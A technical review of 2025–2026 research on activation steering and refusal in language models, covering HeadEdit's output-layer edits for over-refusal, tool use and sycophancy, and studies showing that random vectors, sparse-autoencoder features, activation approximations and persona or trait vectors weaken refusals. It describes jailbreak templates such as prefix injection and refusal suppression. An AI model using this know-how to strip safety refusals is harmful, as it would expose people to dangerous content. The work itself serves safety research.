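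*HeadEdit* (He, Zhao et al., 2026) avoids the second run by using information already in the activation that enters the unembedding. This activation can contain the right decision even when the output is wrong. For instance, Qwen3-4B called an external tool on 97.8% of the questions it could answer without one. Yet in the tool-use tests, a linear classifier could predict from this activation whether a question needed a tool, scoring 0.939, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

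The method starts from pairs of completions of the same prompt, one undesirable and one desirable. For over-refusal, the undesirable completion is a refusal that the model really gave to a harmless prompt. The desirable one is a reference answer or, if there is none, the answer the same model gives when told that the request is harmless. The program runs the model on both completions and summarises the final activations of each as one vector, g. For pair i it computes the difference

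dᵢ = g(undesirable) − g(desirable)

It then subtracts the average difference from every dᵢ and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix D. Singular value decomposition factors this matrix as D = LΣRᵀ. The columns of R are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the variation between pairs they capture. The first r columns form a matrix V, with r between one and eight in these experiments.

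HeadEdit subtracts the average to discard what all the pairs have in common, such as tone and format, and keep what varies with the prompt. Contrastive activation addition instead uses only the average. Subtracting the average can also discard something useful. For tool use in Llama-3.2-3B at rank 8, putting the average direction back into V raised accuracy from 65.6% to 66.8%.

When the model answers a new prompt, the program changes the final activation h to

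h′ = (I − αVVᵀ)h

The product VVᵀh is the part of h that lies along the chosen directions. With α = 1, the edit removes that part. Directional ablation removes a refusal direction in much the same way, but this edit acts only at this last point in the network. A value of α between 0 and 1 shrinks the part, and a value above 1 reverses its sign.

The same logits would result from a change to the unembedding matrix W_U, as one line of algebra shows:

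W_U h′ = W_U(I − αVVᵀ)h = (W_U − αW_U VVᵀ)h

HeadEdit changes the unembedding matrix by −αW_U VVᵀ. This is the product of −αW_U V, which has r columns, and Vᵀ, which has r rows, so its rank is at most r. HeadEdit is therefore equivalent to a low-rank adapter BA on the unembedding, with B = −αW_U V and A = Vᵀ. It needs no gradient training because A comes from the decomposition and B is computed from A and the model's weights.

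The correction to the logits is

Δz = −α(W_U V)(Vᵀh)

Each column of W_U V is a fixed pattern of bonuses and penalties across the vocabulary. The r numbers in Vᵀh, which depend on the prompt, set the size and sign of each pattern.

A small example shows why this can help. Suppose the activation is (a, b, 1), where a measures how alarming the words are and b how harmful the request is. The logit of "Sorry" is a + b, and the logit of "Sure" is always 1. A harmful request with mild wording has a = 0.5 and b = 2.5, while a harmless question with alarming wording has a = 2.5 and b = 0.5. Both give "Sorry" a logit of 3, so the model refuses each with probability 0.88, and the fixed bias of +3 would lower both probabilities to 0.27. If V contains only the first direction and α = 1, the edit removes a. The logit of "Sorry" falls to 2.5 on the harmful request and 0.5 on the harmless question, so the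 model refuses them with probabilities 0.82 and 0.38.

The example works because harm and alarming wording occupy separate directions and V captures only the wording. A harmful request with very alarming wording would also lose much of its refusal score. Only a test can show whether a real V separates the two well enough.

In their experiments, He and colleagues edited only the first token of each answer and used greedy decoding. Because the edit comes after the last layer, an answer either begins with a different token or stays the same. All the effects of HeadEdit below therefore come from changing one token. They are further evidence of how much an answer depends on its opening in models from 2024 and 2025.

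### Effects on harmful requests

The researchers compared HeadEdit with four ways of steering inside the network, using the same pairs for all. Besides contrastive activation addition, they tested representation engineering, which adds the main direction of variation between pairs instead of the average, and Spherical Steering, which rotates the activation towards the desired behaviour without changing its length. These three methods act throughout the answer. The fourth, SADI-Head, multiplies the outputs of selected attention heads at the end of the prompt.

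For a fifth comparison, the researchers added a rank-16 adapter to the attention and MLP matrices and trained it with direct preference optimisation, which makes the desirable completion in each pair more likely relative to the undesirable one.

The over-refusal test used harmless prompts from OR-Bench, many of which contain sensitive words, and harmful requests from SORRY-Bench. Each cell below shows the percentage of harmless prompts answered, followed by the percentage of harmful requests answered. A good edit raises the first percentage without raising the second.

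| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 57.3 / 29.5 | 63.4 / 27.3 | 90.8 / 31.8 |
| HeadEdit | 72.2 / 29.5 | 69.5 / 27.3 | 93.1 / 31.8 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 70.2 / 31.8 | 61.1 / 25.0 | 99.3 / 42.6 |
| Representation engineering | 59.5 / 25.0 | 64.1 / 27.3 | 98.1 / 41.2 |
| SADI-Head | 68.1 / 29.0 | 69.1 / 28.1 | 93.7 / 33.8 |
| Spherical Steering | 67.0 / 21.6 | 69.9 / 28.4 | 95.0 / 32.1 |
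| Adapter | 67.9 / 25.0 | 84.7 / 34.1 | 99.5 / 58.5 |
| Adapter with HeadEdit | 71.0 / 38.6 | 78.6 / 31.8 | 100.0 / 51.7 |

HeadEdit made all three models answer more harmless prompts without changing their harmful compliance. In Llama, contrastive activation addition raised harmful compliance by 10.8 points and representation engineering raised it by 9.4. The other two steering methods did much better. With Spherical Steering, Llama answered slightly more harmless prompts than with HeadEdit, and its harmful compliance was only 0.3 points above the unmodified model's. In Qwen, Spherical Steering lowered harmful compliance by 7.9 points. So the results don't show that editing inside the network necessarily weakens refusals more than editing at the output.

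How the researchers chose their settings also helps to explain HeadEdit's result. On a separate development set, they looked for the rank and α that gave the highest accuracy without letting the refusal rate on harmful requests fall below the unmodified model's. They used the same kind of selection for the other methods, but for some of them refusals still fell on the test prompts, so selection doesn't fully explain HeadEdit's result. The table doesn't show how HeadEdit would affect refusals if a developer tuned it only to answer more harmless questions.

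He and colleagues rank the methods by accuracy over both kinds of prompt, and HeadEdit comes first on Llama with 86.9%. This ranking is unreliable because accuracy is an average of the two rates, weighted by the number of prompts of each kind, and that mix seems to differ between methods. The published figures for Llama fit about three harmless prompts per harmful one for HeadEdit and the unmodified model, but only about two for the four steering methods. At three to one throughout, contrastive activation addition would lead with 88.8%, despite its extra harmful answers. At two to one, Spherical Steering would lead with about 86%, and HeadEdit would get 84.8%. The separate rates in the table are therefore more informative than a ranking by accuracy.

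Individual answers can also change while the refusal rate stays the same. In one published example, someone asks Llama for ways to target undecided voters with AI-generated political messages. The unmodified model gives general advice that stresses transparency. After the edit to reduce over-refusal, it declines to help. Whether this is a mistake or an improvement depends on whether one considers the request harmful.

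He and colleagues tested plain harmful requests but no jailbreak prompts. Jailbreak prompts often leave a model closer to complying, so they could expose damage that these tests missed. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 mini sort replies only into answers and refusals, so the harmful compliance figures don't measure how dangerous the answers were.

### Needed tool calls, sycophancy and general abilities

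In the tool-use task, the researchers selected settings by overall accuracy alone, with no minimum for needed calls, and HeadEdit reduced needed calls as well as unnecessary ones. They counted a call as unnecessary if the model could answer the question unaided, and as needed if it couldn't. Qwen's unnecessary calls fell from 97.8% to 52.9%, and its needed calls from 99.7% to 80.9%. Llama's unnecessary calls fell from 100.0% to 68.3%, and its needed calls from 98.3% to 86.6%. Gemma's unnecessary calls fell from 32.2% to 18.8%, and its needed calls from 42.2% to 38.7%.

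HeadEdit still raised overall accuracy in every model, by 9.1 points in Qwen, 2.9 in Gemma and 3.8 in Llama. Contrastive activation addition did better in Llama, with 70.0% against HeadEdit's 67.0%. The rate of unnecessary calls can be misleading on its own. SADI-Head reduced it to 5.8% in Llama, but the model then made only 11.5% of the calls it needed, and accuracy dropped from 63.2% to 41.1%.

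The third task tested factual sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer or accepts a false one because the user pushes back. Of the three tasks, it is the closest to a test of honesty. The table shows the percentage of factually correct answers under this pressure.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 37.8 | 25.3 | 42.7 |
| HeadEdit | 47.1 | 30.9 | 49.4 |
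| Best of the four steering methods | 45.7 | 26.5 | 44.5 |
| Adapter | 53.0 | 31.5 | 61.0 |

HeadEdit beat all the steering methods here, but the adapter did even better, especially in Llama. The tests contained only cases where the user was wrong or gave no evidence, so they can't show whether the edited models also became slower to accept a valid correction.

The researchers tested whether each edit damaged general abilities, using MATH-500 (a set of competition problems) and a difficult subset of GPQA. Qwen's sycophancy edit lowered its MATH-500 accuracy by 5.2 points but raised its GPQA accuracy by 3.8. Qwen's other four results changed by at most 1.1 points. Gemma's and Llama's MATH-500 scores changed by at most 0.8 points, though Llama lost between 0.6 and 3.2 points on GPQA.

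A drop of 5.2 points is notable for an edit that affects one token, but the opening of an answer can influence how a model approaches a problem. The last-layer vector of Sinii and colleagues improved performance in mathematics largely by making answers begin with "To". One published answer from Qwen with the sycophancy edit begins mid-sentence with "question is about who" but still reaches the right answer.

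He and colleagues measured refusals only for the over-refusal edit, not for the tool-use and sycophancy edits, and none of their tests covers moral or political judgments. A sycophancy edit could plausibly strengthen refusals by making a model firmer when a user insists on a harmful request, or weaken them by suppressing apologetic openings, including those that begin refusals.

### The adapter and the limits of the comparison

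The over-refusal adapter caused the largest loss of refusals in the study. In Llama, it raised harmful compliance from 31.8% to 58.5%, while the share of harmless prompts answered rose only from 90.8% to 99.5%. In Gemma, it raised the share of harmless prompts answered by 21.3 points, the largest gain of any single method, and harmful compliance by 6.8 points. In Qwen, it lowered harmful compliance by 4.5 points.

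The training pairs probably explain much of the damage in Llama. They contained only harmless prompts, and the desirable completion was always an answer, so the adapter had no examples of when to keep refusing. HeadEdit and the steering methods used the same pairs, but they had far fewer adjustable values and so less capacity to learn a general tendency to answer.

HeadEdit's good results did not fully carry over to the adapted models. When the researchers applied it using the directions and settings they had selected for the original models, harmful compliance rose from 25.0% to 38.6% in Qwen. It fell from 34.1% to 31.8% in Gemma and from 58.5% to 51.7% in Llama. The Qwen percentages are consistent with a test of only 44 harmful requests, which would mean a rise from 11 answers to 17. Even so, the result suggests that a developer who updates a model should retest a HeadEdit correction before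 reusing it.

The two methods also raise and lower different tokens. In Qwen, HeadEdit's directions could produce only 6.9% of the adapter's change to the logits, measured by squared size. Yet the numbers Vᵀh from the original model predicted 57.0% of the variation in the adapter's changes on new prompts, so both methods seem to respond to similar information about the prompt.

These comparisons change several things at once. The adapter differs from HeadEdit in its place in the network, its size, its training and the number of tokens it affects. The steering methods differ in their place in the network and, in most cases, in how long they act. Only one experiment tested another method under conditions close to HeadEdit's. In Qwen, the researchers applied contrastive activation addition after the last layer and only at the last token of the prompt. This changed the logits on every prompt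 but never changed the first token or the answer.

Apart from the final normalisation, adding a fixed vector v at that point is the same as adding the fixed logit bias W_U v. The experiment therefore compares a fixed bias with a prompt-dependent correction at nearly the same place, and only the prompt-dependent correction changed behaviour. The comparison is limited because the researchers report only one strength of the fixed vector per task, and a stronger one might have changed some answers. HeadEdit had almost no effect when they gave it random directions and matched the overall size of the logit changes, so the choice of directions mattered as well as the place.

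## Steering in random directions and along harmless features

Random directions had almost no effect when He and colleagues used them at the output layer, but steering with a random vector in the middle of the network can sometimes make a model write a bomb-building tutorial. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Random vectors are a useful baseline because they have no intended effect, so any change they cause in refusals is spillover. If a vector for a cheerful tone weakens refusals no more than a random vector of the same length, the cheerful tone is probably not the cause.

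### How the experiment worked

The researchers steered chat models with 3 to 70 billion parameters from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Falcon3 and FalconH1). They prompted the models with the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm. Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests.

They drew each vector v so that every direction in the activation space was equally likely, and scaled it to length one. They then added αv to the residual stream after one layer, at every token of the prompt and the answer except special tokens such as those that open a turn. Activations are longer in some models and layers than in others, so they set the strength relative to the average activation length μ at the chosen layer:

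α = c · μ

The tested values of c, from 0.25 to 2, produce large disturbances. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any given activation, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the new length. At c = 0.75, adding the vector makes an activation of average length √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25 times as long and turns it by about 37 degrees.

The main experiments used the middle layer, and others used layers a third and two thirds of the way through the model. A second language model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each answer contained harmful content that carried out the request. An answer with a disclaimer could still count as harmful, but incoherent or repetitive text always counted as safe. People checked 100 answers that the judge had labelled harmful and agreed with the label on 94. The researchers did not check how many harmful answers the judge missed.

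### Compliance by model, layer and strength

Korznikov and colleagues first tried many settings on the bomb-making request alone, with 1,000 vectors for each setting. They then ran all 100 requests at moderate strengths, which they chose because those strengths did little harm to general abilities. At a strength of c = 0.75, Llama-3.1-8B lost less than 1% on the MMLU exam.

| Model | Requests | Strength c | Harmful compliance, averaged over random vectors |
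|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | all 100 | 0.75 | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | all 100 | 0.5 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | bomb-making only | 2.0 | 18% |
| Falcon3-7B | bomb-making only | 0.75 | 3% (its highest) |

The first row means that Llama, with one random vector added, would give harmful answers to about five of the 100 requests on average. The type of request mattered more than the choice between these two models. Llama complied with 13% of fraud requests but only 0.1% of requests in the sexual content and economic harm categories.

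Stronger steering did not always increase harmful compliance. Falcon's compliance fell back above c = 0.75 because its answers became nonsense, which the judge counted as safe. In Llama, compliance with the bomb-making request peaked with steering at layer 16 of 32 and dropped sharply in late layers. This comparison across layers rests on a single request, but it is fairer than most because the steering strength was the same fraction of the activation length at every layer and there was no intended effect to match across layers.

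The first version of *The Rogue Scalpel* gave a range of 2% to 27% for random directions. Its abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference and the revised paper of February 2026 both give 1% to 13%. All the figures here come from the revised paper. The researchers don't explain the change. The new range doesn't cover every setting, since the table includes one at 18%.

### Features with harmless meanings

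A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations at one layer by adding together a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each vector is called a feature. Many features are active mainly on text with one recognisable theme, so researchers label them by theme and use them as steering vectors.

Korznikov and colleagues steered with 1,000 features from an autoencoder that the company Goodfire had trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. At c = 0.75, average compliance over the 100 requests was 4.6%, the same as for random vectors, but the random vectors acted at a different layer, in the middle of the network. On the bomb-making request, with layer and strength held equal, features gave compliance rates 1 to 4 percentage points higher than random vectors. So features are about as damaging as random directions and possibly somewhat worse, but the evidence that they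 are worse comes from one request.

Of the 1,000 features, 817 made Llama answer at least one harmful request and 353 made it answer at least five. Of 1,000 random vectors, 387 made Llama answer at least five, and 313 in 1,000 did the same for Qwen. The first version of the paper gave 668 instead of 353 for the features, and one caption in the revision still does, so the researchers must have judged the answers again or rerun the experiment.

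The features' labels did not indicate which ones would weaken safety. The most damaging feature, which led the model to comply with 35 harmful requests, represented modal verbs such as "might". Features for offering a list of options and for brand identity were also among the most damaging. The researchers also tried the brand-identity feature through Goodfire's public steering service at its default settings. When asked for a scam email, Llama said it wasn't really going to write one, then wrote it. With other requests, it presented the harmful text as fiction or as a thought experiment. These answers were harmful despite their cautious openings, perhaps because the vector continued to act at every later token.

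Steering with a feature can also have its intended effect and still weaken safety. Steering with a feature for Portuguese made Llama answer in Portuguese and also made it comply with a request it had refused in English.

A feature's label describes the text on which the feature is active, not what happens when someone adds the feature to other activations. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied how Qwen3-1.7B refuses to answer questions about facts the model hasn't learned. Its usual refusal began "As of my knowledge cutoff". One feature associated with apologies was active on 97% of these refusals, but pushing activations along it never produced an apologetic opening, even at strengths where a feature for the word "as" made the model begin a refusal on all 30 test questions.

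Screening features by their effects is difficult too. A feature that makes the model comply with one harmful request often fails on the next, so a test on a few requests can miss it. Korznikov and colleagues also found that vectors of this kind can be combined to weaken refusal across many more requests.

### Is it the direction or the size?

Li and colleagues attribute the damage from their trait vectors to overlap with refusal directions. But the 30 most damaging features in Llama had an average cosine similarity of only 0.027 with the standard refusal direction. If overlap doesn't explain the damage from these features, any large disturbance may weaken refusal.

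The size of a steering vector could weaken refusal on its own, because each later layer rescales its input to a standard length before using it. If steering makes an activation 1.25 times as long, the rescaling shrinks the original contents by the same factor, so a refusal signal of 10 reaches the next layer as 8. At c = 2 the activation is 2.24 times as long, and the signal arrives as 4.5. The model would then answer a request it would otherwise have narrowly refused, whatever the vector's direction. Korznikov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

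This explanation is incomplete, because it predicts the same loss for every vector of a given length. The 1,000 features had an average success rate of 4.6% over 100 requests. If they had all been equally dangerous and successes had fallen at random, fewer than ten features would have had no successes. In fact, 183 had none and one had 35. Direction therefore matters a lot, although nobody can yet tell from a feature's label which directions are dangerous.

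Edits unrelated to steering also provide evidence of general fragility. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, studied shortcuts that speed up models by computing activations less exactly. One shortcut sets the smallest MLP activations to zero. The table shows its effect on Llama-3.1-8B on 520 harmful requests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

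| Share of entries set to zero | Perplexity | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.05 | 0.19% |
| 10% | 8.05 | 5.00% |
| 25% | 8.09 | 28.85% |
| 50% | 8.57 | 57.12% |
| 90% | 206.47 | 0.02% |

The model stopped refusing reliably long before it lost fluency. At the last step it produced mostly gibberish, which is useless even to an attacker. Zhang and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in compliance when they added random noise to the MLPs of ten chat models. At the noise level that weakened refusals most, Llama-2-7B answered 56.7% of the requests instead of 1.3%, while its perplexity rose only from 7.84 to 7.91.

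These rates are far above the 4.6% for random steering, but the researchers who tested noise added it at every layer, reported the level that did the most damage, and used a different set of requests. When they varied the layers, noise in roughly the first four to seven did most of the harm, and noise confined to later layers did very little. Korznikov and colleagues instead found that random steering did the most harm to Llama in the middle layers, but in both studies late disturbances did the least harm.

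In Kazei's controls, the direction of a push also determined its effect until the push became very large. Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B's activation only once, after the last layer and at the last token of the prompt. Pushes along three random directions had no effect when they were no longer than the activation itself, but a longer push along one of them made the model stop refusing some questions. A push along a learned refusal direction changed the opening of most answers even when it was slightly shorter than the activation. The experiment had only 30 questions of each kind, and a model may refuse questions about unknown facts through a different mechanism from the one it uses for harmful requests.

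In Gemma 2 2B, where Kazei intervened at an earlier layer, steering in some random directions had the opposite effect and created refusals. When the steering vector was about 0.3 times as long as the activation, two random directions turned 3% to 7% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 30% for the learned direction. At 0.9 times the length, random directions turned up to 20% into refusals, and the learned direction 40%.

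The models in *The Rogue Scalpel* started at 0% compliance with harmful requests, so a disturbance could only raise the figure. Korznikov and colleagues did not test harmless requests, and the same vectors might have made the models refuse some of those. Their result is therefore compatible with steering that disrupts the decision to comply or refuse in both directions.

### What a fair control requires

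Because steering strength affects the result, a random control is informative only when its strength is known and equal to that of the steering it is compared with. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that steering along a randomly chosen feature brought refusals close to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts, a much larger effect than a few percent. Stronger steering could explain part of the gap, and counting refusals instead of harmful answers could explain another part.

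*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) also requires features and ordinary steering vectors to be compared at matched strengths, not at an unmatched default. Experiments that edit features should also include a control that edits random features. In *REINS* (2026), the tested edit switches off selected features, and the control switches off an equal number chosen at random.

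Steering with a random vector in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, at three quarters of the activation length, raises compliance with plain harmful requests by about 5 points. If a vector chosen for some purpose has the same length and also raises compliance by 5 points, it does no more harm than a random one, whereas a 30-point rise indicates an effect specific to its direction. Korznikov and colleagues did not use jailbreak prompts, so those would need a separate baseline.

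One of the co-authors has since acknowledged that effect sizes vary a lot between models and that the team tested only open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters. The co-author did not find it very surprising that random vectors can break refusal, since earlier work had shown how easily a single direction undoes it. The newer worry is that a legitimate user could weaken refusals by accident while steering for something else.

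The co-author also reported results for vectors built by averaging activation differences and meant to make Llama-3.1-8B answer in a given language. Compliance with harmful requests was 12.4% for Russian, 9.9% for Turkish, 2.4% for French and 0.9% for Arabic. The first two rates are well above the random baseline and the last two are below it, even though all four vectors had the same kind of purpose. The co-author suspects that the ranking is specific to this model.

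## Steering character traits, and removing the part that harms safety

Steering a character trait is more worrying than steering the language of an answer, because a trait such as eagerness to please seems close to compliance. Li and colleagues tested whether nine trait vectors weaken refusals, and in a follow-up two of the same researchers tried to remove the part of each vector that does the harm.

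### Nine traits in six models

The nine traits were sycophancy, openness, hallucination, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, opposition to LGBTQ rights, and self-awareness (here, confidence in being a capable text model). The researchers steered Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5 (3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters). In each model they chose one layer, between 44% and 75% of the way through, where the vectors strongly affected answers to harmless prompts. They multiplied each vector by values from −1.5 to 1.5.

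They gave the models the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, both plain and inside two jailbreak templates. Prefix injection tells the model to start its answer with a given agreeable sentence, and refusal suppression forbids the usual refusal phrases. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and the researchers left incoherent ones out of the attack success rate.

Attack success rose by up to 57 points or fell by up to 50, depending on the trait. The vectors for sycophancy, openness and self-awareness generally raised it, while those for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered it. Reversing the sign of the multiplier roughly reversed these effects. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

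In one example, Qwen-14B refused to explain how to make and distribute counterfeit money, with or without the sycophancy vector. When the request was placed inside either template, the unsteered model still refused, but the steered model gave instructions.

The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. In the paper's opening example, self-awareness steering raises Qwen-14B's attack success rate on harmful requests from 4% to 42% without a jailbreak. The follow-up used a different judge and found a rise of at most 8.1 percentage points for the same trait and model, also without a jailbreak.

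The evidence that steering left general abilities intact is also weak. Gemma scored 22.0% on the MMLU exam both with and without steering, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen-7B scored 46.1% without steering, but the same model scored 73.0% in the follow-up, so the first test probably did not measure its knowledge well.

### Does overlap with the refusal direction explain the harm?

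Li and colleagues suggest that a trait vector weakens safety when it points partly against the refusal direction r̂. Adding mv to an activation changes its component along r̂ by

m · ‖v‖ · cos(v, r̂)

where m is the multiplier. If the cosine is negative, a positive multiplier pushes the activation away from refusal and a negative one pushes it towards refusal.

To test this, they summarised the effect of each vector on attack success (ASR) as a slope:

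slope = (ASR at m = 1.5 − ASR at m = −1.5) / 3

For each model, they then fitted a straight line, slope = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r̂), to the nine vectors. The table shows R², the share of the variation in slopes that the line accounts for.

| Model | Plain requests | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Llama 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
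| Qwen 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Under prefix injection, which the researchers treat as the main test, R² was between 0.85 and 0.91 in five models but only 0.02 in Qwen 3B. Steering changed Qwen 3B's attack success by an average of 1.4 points in this test, so there was little variation to explain. In Qwen 14B, γ₁ was −181, so a vector with a cosine 0.1 lower than another's has a predicted slope 18 points higher. At a multiplier of 1.5, that is a predicted 27 extra points of attack success.

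The researchers conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap, since γ₁ went from −125 in Qwen 7B to −193 in Qwen 32B. Their conclusion holds only for the jailbreak templates, because on plain requests γ₁ stayed between −20 and −29 in all four Qwen models.

With only nine vectors, a correlation of −0.92 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.98 to −0.66 by the standard formula, which corresponds to an R² between 0.43 and 0.97. Even this interval assumes that the vectors are independent, but their cosines fall into two groups, one positive and one negative. A line fitted through two groups can have a high R² even if the cosine predicts nothing within either group. Repeating the test in six models provides less evidence than six independent tests would, because the traits were the same each time and four of the models belong to one family.

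A correlation also doesn't show that the overlap causes the harm. For example, the questions used to build the sycophancy and self-awareness vectors may contrast saying yes with saying no. Each vector would then contain a general willingness to agree, which could both lower its cosine with the refusal direction and raise attack success by a mechanism other than the overlap.

The slope also misses harm in both directions. In the follow-up's tests of Llama-3.1-8B, steering at −1.5 raised the success rate of one automated jailbreak method by 23.6 points on average, and steering at +1.5 raised it by 29.9. The slope would be only (29.9 − 23.6) / 3 = 2.1, which would make the vector look nearly harmless. Overlap with a single refusal direction can't explain this pattern, because opposite multipliers would then change the success rate in opposite directions.

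In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B with vectors for the Big Five personality traits. They added the vectors at eight layers and tested about 380 harmful prompts. With a neutral system prompt and no steering, 3.3% of attacks succeeded.

| Trait | Attack success when steered high | Attack success when steered low |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 81.0% | 40.7% |
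| Conscientiousness | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Extraversion | 48.0% | 62.5% |
| Agreeableness | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Neuroticism | 8.7% | 62.5% |

The conscientiousness direction had the most negative cosine with the refusal direction, between −0.13 and −0.22 depending on the layer, and neuroticism was the only trait with a positive cosine. These cosines correctly predict which end of each of the two traits is more dangerous. But they also predict that steering towards low conscientiousness would strengthen refusals, when in fact it raised attack success to nine times the unsteered rate.

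Attack success on Llama was 3.7% when the system prompt told it to be conscientious and agreeable, but 81.8% when it was steered towards the same two traits. Average attack success under steering was much lower in Gemma-3-27B (10.8%), Qwen3.5-9B (9.4%) and Qwen3.5-27B (3.5%). These models may not be more robust, because *Persona Non Grata* used steering vectors of the same length in every model, and a vector of a given length disturbs a model less if the model's activations are longer.

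A vector that overlaps only modestly with the refusal direction can also greatly reduce refusals. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) added a vector for a compliant character at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18, yet the refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. About 42% of the answers got past the refusal, and most of the rest were too degraded to count as real compliance. The overlap is not negligible, since two random directions in this model's 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value.

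However, the vector did more than cancel the refusal signal. When Zhong and Li added the refusal direction back at layer 14, the model still refused only 2.6% of requests, and adding it at layer 22 raised refusals to 42.8%. Removing the activation's component along the character vector at layer 22 raised refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there had no effect. Zhong and Li conclude that the character vector blocks the expression of refusal in late layers. Refusals recovered most, to 96.8%, when they removed the component at layer 20 immediately after adding the vector there, but this is weaker evidence because it mostly undoes the edit.

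### Removing the overlap

If overlap with the refusal direction causes the harm, subtracting it from the steering vector should prevent the harm. Suppose the refusal direction is r̂ = (1, 0) and the steering vector is v = (−0.6, 0.8), where the second number represents the trait. The dot product is

r̂ᵀv = 1 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −0.6

Subtracting the overlap gives

v − (−0.6)r̂ = (−0.6, 0.8) + (0.6, 0) = (0, 0.8)

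This vector has length 0.8, so dividing by 0.8 restores the original length of 1 and gives (0, 1). If an activation has a refusal component of 5, the original vector lowers it to 4.4, while the corrected one leaves it at 5. Rescaling also strengthens the push towards the trait by 25% here, but would strengthen it by less than 2% with a more realistic cosine of −0.18.

Li and colleagues removed the overlap without rescaling. The average absolute change in attack success typically shrank by only 15% to 25%. In Qwen 14B under prefix injection, it fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. This suggests that the overlap causes some of the harm but that most of it has another source. The cosine may predict the damage so well because vectors that oppose the refusal direction tend to contain something else harmful.

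The researchers offer two explanations for the limited success. Refusal may depend on additional directions, or later layers may turn the corrected vector back into one that reduces refusal.

Adding a third number to each vector shows how other refusal directions could matter. Suppose (0, 0, 1) is a second refusal direction and the steering vector is (−0.6, 0.64, −0.48). Removing the overlap with the first refusal direction leaves (0, 0.64, −0.48), and rescaling this to the original length gives (0, 0.8, −0.6). The push against the second refusal direction has grown from 0.48 to 0.6.

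In this example, a better choice of direction would solve the problem in one step. The vector's total overlap with the two refusal directions is (−0.6, 0, −0.48). Removing the direction of that overlap leaves (0, 0.64, 0), which no longer pushes against refusal. In a real model, researchers don't know every direction that matters, so they have to search for the one to remove.

### Constrained ablation

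Li and Kasneci carry out this search by gradient descent. Constrained ablation looks for a unit vector b and computes the corrected steering vector as

v* = v − b(bᵀv), rescaled to the length of v

Starting from a random b, the program repeats four steps:

1. It measures lost refusals on harmful prompts, some of them inside jailbreak templates. For each refusal token, it takes the probability p in the unsteered model and q in the steered model, and adds up p log(p/q). If p is 0.8 and steering lowers it to 0.4, the token contributes 0.55 to this safety loss. If steering raises it to 0.9, the contribution is −0.09, so the search also rewards refusing more than the unsteered model does.
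2. It measures lost effect on prompts that bring out the trait. This is the KL divergence between the model's outputs with the corrected vector and with the original one, over 16 tokens.
3. It measures added refusals on harmless prompts that sound harmful, using a similar sum over refusal tokens.
4. It changes b to reduce the safety loss while keeping the other two losses within set limits.

To enforce the limits, it minimises

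L_safety + λₑ(L_effect − εₑ) + λ_f(L_over-refusal − ε_f)

The limit εₑ is a small positive number, and ε_f is zero. When a loss exceeds its limit, the program raises that loss's weight λ, which increases the penalty for the violation in later steps. When the loss is within its limit, the program lowers the weight, but never below zero. The method doesn't guarantee the best possible b, but in practice the losses settled close to their limits. For the two smaller models, a run took about 90 minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

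Li and Kasneci tested corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness because the models responded to these traits most reliably. They used plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak. Each table cell gives the mean attack success over all traits and request types at a multiplier of 1, followed by the highest for any combination.

| Version | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
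| Unsteered | 24.5% / 43.5% | 9.0% / 20.6% | 1.5% / 4.7% |
| Original vector | 35.0% / 63.5% | 26.8% / 59.5% | 12.5% / 51.2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% / 61.4% | 18.8% / 35.9% | 10.8% / 51.4% |
| Constrained ablation | 15.7% / 29.5% | 7.5% / 20.3% | 2.3% / 8.3% |

The 63.5% for Qwen-7B is a rate, 20 points above the worst result without steering, although the paper's text describes it as an increase. Removing the standard refusal direction undid 13% of the mean increase in Qwen-7B, 15% in Llama and 45% in Qwen-14B. Constrained ablation brought both Qwen models below their unsteered rates and left Llama 0.8 points above its unsteered rate.

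The corrected vectors still produced the traits. On a judge's scale from 0 to 10, they kept 104.9% of the original effect on average in Qwen-7B and 112.6% in Llama. In Qwen-14B, they kept 87.6% overall but only about 75% under positive steering. The loss in Qwen-14B depends partly on the chosen limit. With a tighter limit, the power-seeking vector kept 93% of its effect, and attack success was still 2.7 points below the unsteered rate.

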